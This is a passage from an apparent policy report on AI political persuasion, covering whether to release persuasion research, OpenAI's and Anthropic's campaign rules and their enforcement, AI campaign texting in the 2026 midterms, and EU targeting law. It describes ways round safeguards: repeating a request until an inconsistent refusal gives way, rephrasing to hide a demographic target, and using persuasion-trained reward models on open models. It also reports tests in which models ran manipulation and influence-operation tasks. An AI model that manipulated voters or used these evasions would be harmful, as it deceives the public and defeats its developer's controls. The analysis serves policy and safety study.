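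Whether to publish depends partly on what would be released. Shevlane and Dafoe note that AI researchers can choose among basic results, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools, each of which helps different people. For research on tailored messages, the main items are effect estimates, prompts, working software, models trained to persuade and data on group opinions.

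### What each item adds

Campaigns can use effect estimates to decide where to focus their effort. A campaign could learn from the UK results, for example, to have its chatbot supply facts and not to expect much from voter profiles. Campaigns that pretest already know which of their own advertisements work, but comparing 19 models and eight prompting strategies goes well beyond an ordinary pretest.

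Publishing a prompt usually reveals little beyond what the published estimates already show. The Oxford prompts told GPT-4 in plain language to tailor its argument to the reader, and the resulting messages did no better than generic ones. The UK instruction to supply information did help, but probably because of the idea rather than the exact wording. Publishing this finding but withholding the prompt would protect almost nothing, because a reader could write a similar instruction in a minute.

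Working software mostly saves labor. Connecting a voter list to a language model does not make any single message more persuasive, but it lets a small staff send many messages. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the US think tank AEI, argues similarly that chatbots could give campaigns with little money a kind of personal contact that once required large budgets and staff. For such a campaign, saving labor may matter more than a fraction of a percentage point in persuasion.

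Of the materials researchers could publish, models trained to persuade add the most to the risk of misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in the preprint that people with little computing power could use a reward model to get around the safeguards in companies' models. The reward model increased persuasiveness most in open models, so it would mainly help people who cannot use a commercial model for their purpose, perhaps because the company would block them.

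The reward model may also make personal data more useful. The supplement to the *Science* manuscript reports the effect of personalization separately for each kind of training, in an analysis that fills in missing final answers with participants' earlier ones. In the second study, personal data added 0.25 percentage points in open models without training for persuasion, which was not statistically significant. It added 0.91 points in open models with the reward model (95% interval 0.06 to 1.76) and 0.99 points in those with both the reward model and fine-tuning (0.13 to 1.85). These intervals are wide enough that the difference between trained and untrained models could be due to chance. But if it is real, the small average benefit of personalization understates what personalization could achieve with a trained model.

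Poll results on group opinions add little, because survey organizations already publish them and the results don't show what would change anyone's mind. Records that link a message to a reader and a measured change in opinion are more valuable, because someone can train a model on them.

### Who would use it

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a finding mainly helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply it but not to discover it independently. A national campaign with its own data team may not need the Oxford application, and a local activist who cannot program may not be able to run its code. Small consultancies and technically skilled volunteers fall between the two and would save the most work. Publishing prompts and effect estimates helps a much larger group, because using them takes hardly any skill.

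To use a persuasion-trained model, a campaign would have to run the chatbot and the reward model together, pay for the many discarded drafts, and find voters willing to have a long political conversation. A propagandist with fake social media accounts could avoid having to find such voters, but nobody has shown that the reward model would work as well in short public exchanges as it did in nine-minute private chats.

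A campaign that believes in demographic tailoring could collect personal data and send stereotyped messages, harming people's privacy and dignity even if this changed no votes. It is more likely to stop if it learns that tailoring brings little benefit, so there is a reason to publish the effect estimates even when withholding the software.

A propagandist would also want the concealment that the Oxford prompts asked for. Hackenburg and Margetts included it partly because many real microtargeting operations had tried to stay covert. But asking for concealment takes only a sentence or two, so the printed prompts don't help a propagandist much.

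### Whether withholding would work

Withholding a prompt that asks for a message to suit a religious pensioner doesn't stop anyone from using one, because anyone can write it. Effect estimates are harder to produce, but they are easy to pass on once a team has announced them. For example, the Zurich researchers withdrew their summary of the Reddit experiment, but people continued to cite it.

Software is somewhere in between. Hackenburg and Margetts's paper describes what their application does and which OpenAI model it calls, so a competent programmer could rebuild it. Requiring approval for access would still stop someone who wants a finished tool and lacks the skill or patience to make one. It would be less effective against someone who gets a copy from an approved applicant. Shevlane and Dafoe treat such sharing among potential attackers as a separate reason why secrecy can fail.

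Withholding is most likely to work for a persuasion-trained model. Developers cannot take back the weights once people have downloaded them. If the developers keep the weights, an outsider has to repeat the training, including collecting tens of thousands of conversations. A government or a large consultancy could pay for that, but many smaller groups could not. This barrier may not last, because an imitator could generate the training data without recruiting anyone if simulated respondents become accurate enough to replace human participants.

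Keeping a model on a company's servers provides another kind of control, because the company can see who uses it and cut off access. This protection depends on the company and doesn't cover models that people train on their own machines.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this, since every team could use it as an excuse. They suggest asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good answer to a scientist who expects a rival to release a similar reward model. It is less convincing for simple tailoring prompts, because campaigns would write their own even if every researcher withheld theirs.

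### What science and defense would lose

Withholding effect estimates would do the most damage. Lawmakers who had seen only the 81.2% figure from the GPT-4 debates might concentrate on personal data, unaware that the UK experiments found larger gains from other methods and that the most persuasive instructions made some models less accurate. Regulators and AI companies can act on that last finding by checking whether a political chatbot's claims are true.

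Withholding prompts would make the estimates hard to interpret. In the dispute over the Oxford experiment, for example, readers could check how the instructions given to GPT-4 differed between tailored and generic messages because the prompts were available.

Withholding software hinders other researchers more when they cannot easily obtain or rebuild it. Argyle and colleagues argue that language models can help researchers overcome shortages of data that have held back the study of persuasion, and Hackenburg and Margetts present their own application as a method for future experiments. Making every team build its own version wastes time and introduces small differences that can make results hard to compare. Releasing software on request reduces these problems if the people who control access respond promptly and fairly. It is less helpful to a student without connections, or to a critic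 whom the original researchers have reason to refuse.

Research teams can publish data and other materials without releasing a working tool. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues posted the raw data, the analysis notebooks and the messages written by GPT-4 and human experts. Readers can therefore check the statistics and judge whether the messages differed in quality. A correction archive that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* contains deidentified tables and no executable code. Someone with only those tables could check the numbers but could not rerun the conversations.

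Because the UK team's conversations are private, outside researchers can't answer some questions about the results. They can use aggregated data to confirm that personalization added 0.43 points, but not to find out why it added so little. The chatbots may have ignored the personal data or used it badly, for instance, and someone would have to read the conversations to know. Giving approved researchers access in a secure setting would protect participants better than posting the files, and would also keep the data from people who wanted to train a persuasive model.

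Withholding persuasion-trained models would also have a downside, because the same ability has good uses. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, including ones the conversation had not addressed. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that AI chatbots reduced polarization in two online trials with representative US samples. A more persuasive model might do both more effectively. But a health agency or a charity could apply for access to a gated model, so these uses are a better argument against total secrecy than for public release.

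Defensive tools can also help an attacker. The browser extension that Carrella and colleagues imagined would have to score how well an advertisement fits its reader, and a campaign could use the same score to choose which version to send. Islam's evaluation code poses a milder form of this problem. Somebody could use it to pick the most assertive message rather than to expose a bias, though that message may not be more persuasive.

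### What a null result changes

Hackenburg and Margetts were cautious about releasing their code because of what future advances might make possible. They anticipated the simplest objection to this caution, which is that if demographic tailoring adds nothing, releasing a tool for it gives campaigns no extra persuasive power.

This caution has some support, because Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment could not rule out a small advantage from tailoring, even with GPT-4. They also suggested that researchers test models fine-tuned for microtargeting, which they had not tried. A user could connect a better model to the same application, so it could become more useful than it was in 2023.

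If a future model makes tailoring work, most of the new danger will come from that model, because the application only passes it the data and displays its reply. Withholding the application's code would then have delayed people who could not write the connecting software, and stopped very few others. The best defense of withholding it is that doing so also hindered research very little, because the data and prompts were public and serious researchers could ask for the rest.

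The more sensitive findings show how to gain an advantage. Simchon and colleagues showed that a campaign could generate personality-matched advertisements and check them automatically, without paying people to judge each one. They measured only ratings, so the political effect is uncertain, but an automatic check would remove much of the cost of working at scale. The evidence for the UK reward model is stronger because it changed opinions. That model chose only among replies to a single prompt, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that one choosing across several prompting strategies would do better.

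Researchers have not consistently taken more precautions with more persuasive methods. The Oxford researchers restricted software for a method that had shown no average benefit. The UK study found much larger gains from a different method, but its researchers explain only one restriction, which protects privacy. They may have had good reasons for publishing the rest, since regulators and companies needed to know that small open models could become so persuasive. But they could have given that warning with less detail about the training, and it would be useful to know whether they considered doing so.

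Deciding what to release after seeing the results creates another problem. If teams released their tools whenever they found no effect and withheld them whenever they found one, outsiders could infer from the withholding that a method worked. Journals would also receive full materials for failures but only partial materials for successes, although surprising successes most need replication. A team can avoid this by writing its release plan before it collects data, as many of these teams already do with their analysis plans. The plan could set a threshold for restricting access, such as a trained model beating an untrained one by more than 2 points.

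### Who makes the decision

In all three cases, the published explanation for the release comes from the researchers themselves. They know the material best, but they also benefit from appearing open, from other people using their tools, and sometimes from a reputation for having built something dangerous.

Ethics committees provide some outside review. The UK experiments had approval from a committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT's Committee on the Use of Humans as Experimental Subjects. Such committees exist largely to protect participants, but an experiment that treats every participant well can still produce a tool that harms other people.

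The AI Security Institute's involvement suggests a way to partly meet regulators' need for evidence. A government body that helps run an experiment can learn about the trained models directly, without anyone posting them online. Other governments and independent critics would still depend on what the team chose to share, so this arrangement cannot replace publishing the results.

Peer review could add a check, but referees may look only at whether the code works. *Nature*'s review form has a space for remarks on code availability. In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the election study by Lin and colleagues, one of the first three referees left that space blank, and another said that reviewing code was outside their expertise. The third loaded many of the scripts, noted that they came with instructions and reported trouble downloading some of them.

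Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that AI researchers learn from several fields that are more cautious about disclosure, including biosecurity and nuclear security. They also suggest that researchers compare different ways of releasing a result, put extra effort into defensive tools, and share some material only within the scientific community. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a team would still have to weigh the wider benefits of open science separately.

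A journal could put some of this into practice by asking referees whether a less complete release would support replication equally well. The referees would need to understand both the software and how campaigns persuade people, and the *Nature* file suggests that even an understanding of the software is hard to guarantee.

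## AI companies' rules on targeted campaign messages

Campaigns can tailor messages without a research team's software if a commercial chatbot will write them. In late July and early August 2026, the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and ChatGPT wrote several. When the Post repeated the request in early September, ChatGPT declined to write anything "specifically targeted at a demographic group such as moms". Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), which quotes the Post's report at length, also says that ChatGPT wrote an email seeking donations to a particular candidate, then refused the same request later that day.

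OpenAI apparently had not changed its written rule between the tests, since *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page about its usage policy, contained the same bans in early September as in June. The company may have tightened its enforcement in August, or the results may have differed by chance, because a language model's answers to the same request can vary at random. Inconsistent refusals offer little protection. If a model refuses 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks three times has about a 49% chance of getting the message (1 − 0.8³).

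The Post also searched campaign finance disclosures and found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT for internal work but prohibits using it for advertising, which two of the candidates stated they had done. About 30 political action committees and parties had also paid OpenAI, although the biggest spender, the Republican National Committee, had paid only about $9,700. Consultants told the Post that the disclosures understate how many candidates use AI to write to voters. Campaigns have a reason not to disclose it, because studies have found that voters trust a message less when they know AI wrote it.

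Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who advises campaigns on AI, finds the rules arbitrary. He points out that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. Katie Harbath, a consultant and former Meta executive, told the Post that keeping AI out of material for voters can be "a huge disadvantage". Consultants expect more campaigns to leave AI-generated ads to super PACs, outside groups that already run many of the negative ads. Rules that only careful campaigns obey may therefore affect who makes AI-generated material more than how much of it voters see.

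### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Its examples include campaign emails and texts, personalized advertisements, and "individualized or segmented campaign messages", even if a person reviews them before they go out. Users also may not use a model to decide which voter receives which message, build a campaign chatbot that talks to the public, or create fake endorsements and testimonials. They may use OpenAI's models for research, internal memos and data analysis, and for help with a speech or script that a person will deliver.

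This definition covers much more than demographic tailoring, because it includes a generic email sent to every voter. But it leaves out most of the messages in the persuasion experiments. An argument for sanctions on China, for example, mentions no candidate, party or ballot measure, so the ban would apply only if OpenAI treated the argument as lobbying, which it also prohibits. The status of translation is unclear too. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists it as a permitted use, but a campaign that translates a text into Spanish for its Spanish-speaking voters is arguably sending a segmented message.

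OpenAI presents the ban as a precaution while society works out its norms. In an earlier statement quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, the company said it was still trying to understand how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion, and would not allow applications for campaigning until it knew more. Researchers have since answered much of that question, and their results support caution about long persuasive conversations more than caution about demographic targeting.

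Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a similar ban and has relaxed it twice. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes a ban on all political campaigning and lobbying. In 2025, after users complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing, Anthropic replaced it with narrower bans on deception and voter targeting. It called the prohibited activity "misleading or invasive". The word "invasive" suggests that the company was worried about privacy as well as persuasion.

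According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's usage policy no longer explicitly bans "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data." The new version took effect on November 12, 2026, nine days after the midterms, so the old ban still applied while candidates were campaigning. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but dropping an explicit ban is a real change unless another clause covers the same conduct. The company also combined its scattered rules on deception into one section that applies to both commercial and political activity and covers fake accounts, attempts to obscure who is behind a message, and tools for running influence operations.

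| Use | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, since November 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign messages in general | Banned at scale | Allowed unless deceptive | Allowed unless deceptive |
| Tailoring to data about voters | Banned | Banned | No blanket ban |
| Chatbots that contact voters | Banned | Banned if they hide that they are automated | Banned if they obscure who is behind them |
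| Fake people and accounts | Banned | Banned | Banned |

OpenAI and Anthropic had access to much the same research but reached nearly opposite positions on targeting. OpenAI sees the danger in volume and Anthropic sees it in deception, so a campaign that openly sends a different AI-written text to every voter on its list breaks OpenAI's rule but may comply with Anthropic's.

### How companies enforce the rules

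OpenAI has had trouble enforcing its restrictions since at least 2023. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT immediately wrote a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump. A few months earlier, OpenAI had told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of campaign material. The Mozilla Foundation later produced personalized campaign advertisements in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription.

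These rules are hard to enforce partly because companies see a request but not what happens to the answer. A classifier can detect a request for fundraising texts to mothers, but it can't easily distinguish a campaign worker from a student or a journalist. The user can also ask for an appeal about childcare costs without mentioning mothers, then send it only to mothers. Large-scale use is often visible only across many requests, so companies have to monitor accounts as well as individual answers. Many campaigns also buy AI through specialist firms. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* describes a Republican firm that generates hundreds of advertisement variants automatically and Democratic-aligned startups with similar tools. The AI developer's direct customer is then the firm, so the developer may not know which campaign is behind a request.

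Anthropic uses classifiers and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful election requests, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The lower rates suggest that models are worse at recognizing misuse when somebody spreads it over several requests.

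Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

Violations seem to be rare among ordinary users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week and finds that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. That is around five conversations, or about one in every 250 about elections. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be twice as high. More importantly, the published rates describe Claude.ai, the consumer app, while a texting company would probably use the model through Anthropic's developer platform.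 *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse remained rare.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to restrict customers when it suspects a violation, whereas before it reserved the right to do so if it learned of one. The policy also adds warnings and partial limits to the company's possible responses. Acting on suspicion makes sense for violations that are hard to prove, but it also makes mistakes more likely, and a campaign that loses its account two weeks before an election can't wait for an appeal.

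None of these controls works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Its developer can attach conditions to the license but can't see the prompts, refuse a request or close an account. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the startup Delphi for building Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC supporting him. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* notes that the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

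At the time, switching to an open model probably meant accepting a worse chatbot. The UK experiments suggest that the difference can be small, because a reward model made a small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A campaign would still need staff or a paid vendor to set up such a system. Company rules therefore stop casual users and raise costs for small organizations, but do much less to stop well-funded ones.

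### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Several companies sold campaigns the kind of automated conversation that OpenAI prohibits. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, from July 2026, describes three of them: Convos, Vector Political and Akillion. Wilson told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient replies. Convos advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, said the chatbot answers within 30 seconds, in any language. Akillion lets its clients run their own language models, so those clients may not be subject to a large developer's rules.

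Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos prepares its chatbot using biographies, policies and event details supplied by its clients. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. The systems record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

The market was still small in July. Convos had worked with ten campaigns the year before and had reached roughly half of its goal of more than 100 for 2026. Vector Political, which has a product to sell, reported sending 2.5 million texts and having 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. Its partner Marty Santalucia said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These rates imply that 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a longer exchange,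 which is consistent with the reported total if he counts only those exchanges as conversations.

These conversations are more like the chatbot experiments than like demographically tailored messages, because the chatbot responds to a concern the voter states. The companies' figures measure replies rather than opinions, so it is unknown whether the responses change any votes. People who exchange ten texts with a candidate's chatbot may mostly be supporters already.

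Whether voters are told they are messaging with an AI depends on where they live and who contacts them. California and North Dakota require campaigns to state in their first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule when NPR reported. Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first text. Many clients don't want publicity, which Santalucia said was partly because they want to protect their methods and partly because they are unsure how the public will react.

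Some of the strongest criticism comes from other texting companies, which stand to lose business to AI. Josh Justice, chief executive of the texting platform Peerly, thinks it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters, though he said a disclaimer would make it "a lot better". Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, warned that a chatbot may give false information or that users may get it to say horrific things in the candidate's voice. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit helps Democrats with digital campaigning, argued that voters already hate political texts and that campaigns should use AI to find new ways of reaching people.

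### How developers class the risk of persuasion

Besides usage rules for customers, AI developers have internal policies on which dangerous abilities to test for before they release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, leaving persuasion mainly to its usage rules and its monitoring for misuse. That is defensible if the framework is meant for catastrophes, since no experiment described here suggests that a chatbot could swing a national electorate by itself. But the change makes OpenAI more dependent on its campaign rules, which it enforced unevenly in the Post's tests.

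Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a severe risk. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets a level of ability in harmful manipulation that would call for additional safeguards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how the company tests for it. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons that a person can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Under this definition, tailoring a message to mothers doesn't by itself make it manipulative.

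The researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an initial opinion, then either read one-sided information cards or talked to the model for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal in both of its conditions. In one, it was told to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it was not told to use these techniques and was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

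On public policy, participants who talked to the model were more likely than those who read cards to strengthen an opinion in the model's direction, switch to its side or agree to sign a matching petition. They were not detectably more likely to donate part of their bonus. Instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to any of these outcomes.

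Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt tended to change fewer opinions, while those in which it vilified other people or made participants doubt their surroundings tended to change more. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may appeal to fear or guilt because the participant is already resisting.

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the information cards were unusually persuasive and participants found the model repetitive. People in India responded differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model's persuasiveness only on American voters may therefore learn little about its effects in an Indian election.

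The most important limitation for campaign rules is that the researchers studied a model that talks to a person directly and explicitly excluded the use of models to write material for an influence campaign. They also left highly personalized manipulation to future work. A model could therefore pass this evaluation and still be good at writing tailored messages for a campaign to send, the use that OpenAI's rules cover in most detail.

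### Reasons that do not depend on persuasion

A company could have good reasons to restrict demographic targeting even if it changed no votes, the most obvious being privacy. The Brennan Center notes that campaigns rely on large data sets about people's behavior, interests and whereabouts. Chatbots can add information that no voter file contains. For example, someone who asks about health policy may mention an illness without realizing that the campaign could keep that information. NPR reports that campaigns use what people tell chatbots to shape later messages.

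Private messages also make contradictory promises easier. A campaign could tell tenants that its candidate will cap rents and tell landlords that the cap will never pass. Politicians have always been able to do this. Opponents and journalists can find contradictions by comparing public speeches and advertisements, but nobody outside the campaign sees all of its private conversations. A chatbot may also contradict itself by accident if its instructions are vague.

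Targeting can also leave people out. A campaign that targets likely supporters has little reason to explain its policies to anyone else, and people who rarely vote may hear from no one. Automated delivery can exclude people unintentionally. In the Meta test of hiking advertisements, two of the three versions written for older people reached a smaller share of them than a bare photograph did.

The 2026 audit of messages about energy illustrates the risk of stereotyping, since the models used less certain language when writing for women and associated women with home and tradition. A voter may reasonably object to receiving a less certain version of an argument because she is a woman, whether or not it persuades her.

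These reasons don't all favor a ban on tailored writing. The privacy problem comes from collecting and keeping data, so limiting those practices would address it more directly than a ban. Keeping a record of what a campaign told each group would help with contradictory promises. Only stereotyping comes from the tailored writing itself, and a company could reduce it by improving its model.

Campaigns also have legitimate reasons to tailor messages. They may need to explain a pension reform to pensioners, write more simply for people with little schooling or answer a question in Vietnamese. Historically, only large campaigns have had staff for this work. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran in a heavily Republican West Virginia district, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel heard. Carroll makes a similar case in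 Deseret News (2026), where he calls Convos "just as much a tool for the voter", who can text the number back at any time.

In UCI School of Social Sciences' *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), the political scientist Tesler suggests that AI could also mobilize people around the issues they care about most, though he finds the potential for misinformation "really terrifying". Both the benefit and the danger come from the low cost of automated outreach, so a rule that made outreach expensive again would reduce both.

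### Four possible rules

A ban on demographic targeting would do little to limit persuasion. Personalization contributed so little in the UK experiments that a chatbot obeying the ban perfectly would keep about 95% of its effect. The ban would also be easy to evade, because a user could ask for a message about childcare instead of a message for mothers. The best evidence for the ban comes from the pretested immigration videos, where targeting by party did help. However, the researchers matched people with existing videos, so a rule about what language models may write would not have affected them. OpenAI's ban on using its models to assign messages to voters could still affect a campaign that copied the method. Preventing stereotypes and invasive profiling is a better reason for a ban on demographic targeting than preventing persuasion.

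OpenAI's broader ban on campaign messaging covers much more of the measured effect, since generic messages and ordinary chatbot conversations both changed opinions. But it restricts fundraising emails as well as chatbots that argue with thousands of people, even though an email from a campaign's own writer might work just as well. Enforcing the ban consistently denies small campaigns a cheap writing assistant, while larger ones can hire writers or run an open model. If enforcement is inconsistent, campaigns that keep trying get help that others don't. There is still a case for the ban as a temporary measure, as OpenAI describes it, particularly when nobody yet knows how a new model affects voters. That case would be stronger if OpenAI stated what evidence would lead it to lift the ban.

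The experiments give more support to limits on large-scale automated conversation. In the UK studies, replacing a single message with a conversation increased persuasion by seven or eight times as much as personalization did. In the comparison with elite debaters, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. A cap on reply length, which a regulator could write into a rule, might therefore preserve a chatbot's ability to answer questions while removing much of its unusual persuasive power. But shorter answers also contain less information, so the cap could make the chatbot less useful to voters who want details.

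Such a limit may not be urgent, because so few recipients have a real conversation that the average effect across everyone a campaign texts would still be tiny. The limit would matter much more if people began talking to campaign chatbots as readily as they talk to ChatGPT. A sensible version would treat a chatbot that contacts voters differently from one that waits for their questions, because people who ask a campaign for its views expect it to argue for those views.

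The fourth option is to allow campaign use but require disclosure and accuracy. Disclosure alone wouldn't remove the persuasive effect, since the chatbots in the US election experiment changed opinions even though participants knew their purpose. But it does let voters decide whether to reply and what to reveal, so it has to appear in the first message, as California and North Dakota require. A notice at the end comes after the voter has answered.

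A duty of accuracy addresses a harm measured in the experiments, where some models became less accurate under the most persuasive instruction. False claims don't seem to have added to the persuasive effect, so a campaign could correct them without losing much influence. Checking is also feasible, because campaigns could keep transcripts and auditors could examine a random sample, with an AI model doing the first pass as in the UK study. The transcripts would also expose contradictory promises, but auditors would have to remove voters' personal details and the campaign would have to delete the transcripts after a set time. An accuracy rule can't stop a campaign from misleading people by carefully selecting true facts.

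This combination fits the evidence better than a ban on demographic targeting, and it leaves small campaigns free to use AI openly. Its weak point is enforcement, because a company can require disclosure from its customers but not from someone running an open-weight model. Lawmakers would have to place the duty on the campaign or the texting firm, and American experience with political deepfakes suggests that this may be hard. More than 30 states limit the use of deepfakes in campaigns, but the Post reports that states often lack the resources to enforce these laws, and opponents have challenged some of them as unconstitutional.

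## European Union law on targeting and election influence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) limits how campaigns and the firms that carry their messages may use personal data to decide who sees a political advertisement online. It leaves the content of the advertisement to other laws. The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves.

### What the Regulation requires

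The EU definition of political advertising covers messages by or for a party, candidate, elected official or campaign organization, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behavior or a legislative process. Either kind normally has to be paid for, produced in-house or part of an advertising campaign. A company's paid advertisement against an energy bill would therefore count, even if it mentioned no candidate. The definition excludes personal opinions and ordinary journalism.

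The rules on personal data apply only online. They cover targeting, in which an advertiser uses personal data to include or exclude certain people, and delivery, in which a platform's software uses personal data to increase an advertisement's reach. Both are legal only under these conditions:

- whoever controls the data collected it from the person concerned, and did not buy it from a broker;
- the person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent;
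- nobody uses sensitive data for profiling.

Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone, for example to predict their preferences. The sensitive categories come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and political opinions, but not age, sex or education. Consent does not lift this ban. The ban also covers inferred traits, so a platform that labels someone a Catholic because of the pages they visit is using sensitive data even if the label is wrong.

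Advertisers also may not target anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be at least a year below voting age. Where the voting age is 18, this protects children under 17. But advertisers do not have to collect extra data to check ages, so the rule does little for a child whose age the platform doesn't know.

Each paid advertisement needs a label naming its sponsor, and a transparency notice stating the amount spent and the source of the money. If the advertiser used targeting, the notice must also describe the groups it chose, the kinds of data it used, its reasons, and any use of AI to target or deliver the advertisement. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years. A journalist could use them to check whether a party made contradictory promises to different groups.

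Data protection authorities can punish breaches of the targeting rules with fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements

The main rules of Regulation (EU) 2024/900 have applied since October 10, 2025. Google had announced almost a year earlier that it would stop serving political advertisements in the EU. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) wrote that Google was stopping because the definition of political advertising was too broad for it to reliably identify every political advertisement, and because there was no dependable data on local elections in 27 countries. She also worried that technical guidance would come too late. The European Commission published its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation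 (EU) 2024/900* (2025) two days before the rules applied.

Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU on October 6. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company complains of legal uncertainty and says that it would have had to offer a product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users". The Regulation did not require either company to stop selling political advertisements. It permits those that use no personal data, and Meta could have sold them. Candidates can still post on both companies' platforms, but they cannot pay to reach more people.

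Smaller firms also withdrew from political advertising. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, held a meeting in March 2026 and summarized it in its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026). Participants described consent systems as prohibitively expensive for small publishers, and several said the easiest way to comply was to avoid political advertising altogether. Many participants had a commercial interest in looser rules, but there is no doubt that firms withdrew.

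Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 took place after such a withdrawal. *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a brief by the Berlin-based civil liberties group Liberties, describes a pro-government movement that launched 183 political advertisements on Meta's platforms after the ban. Meta later classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences. The movement spent at least €200,000. Other pages posed as local news or as supporters of opposition parties, and AI-generated attack videos became routine. Hungary had no working authority to enforce the Regulation during the campaign.

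Liberties concludes that the platforms' bans did not reduce attempts to influence voters online. Its brief shows that paid advertising continued, but not how much there would have been without the bans, so the bans may still have reduced it. Its evidence about transparency is stronger. An advertiser who passes off a political advertisement as something else provides no transparency notice, so the public learns less about it than it once could have from Meta's advertisement library.

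Enforcement can also be slow where authorities do exist. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb (2026) announced that Berlin's data protection authority had reprimanded, but not fined, four German parties for targeting Facebook users by their political interests during the 2021 election. The authority applied the GDPR, since the Regulation did not exist at the time, and found that the parties had no legal basis for using the data. noyb had complained in 2023, and Germany held another federal election before the authority decided.

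### An advertisement for women over 55

Suppose a party has a language model write an advertisement about pensions and pays a news site to show it only to women over 55. This is targeting, but age and sex are not sensitive data. The party can target this group if the site collected the data from its readers and those readers gave separate, explicit consent to political targeting. The transparency notice must then include a description of the group and the reason for choosing it.

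The notice does not have to mention that AI wrote the text, because the duty covers only AI used for targeting or delivery. The AI Act separately requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. A party that checks its advertisements might therefore be exempt.

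The law is less clear if the site guesses a reader's age from her browsing, because it is debatable whether the site has "collected" that guess from her. The guess could also depend on sensitive data, for instance if the site relies on her interest in articles about menopause. Participants at the EDPB meeting raised this problem about demographic data and proxies in general.

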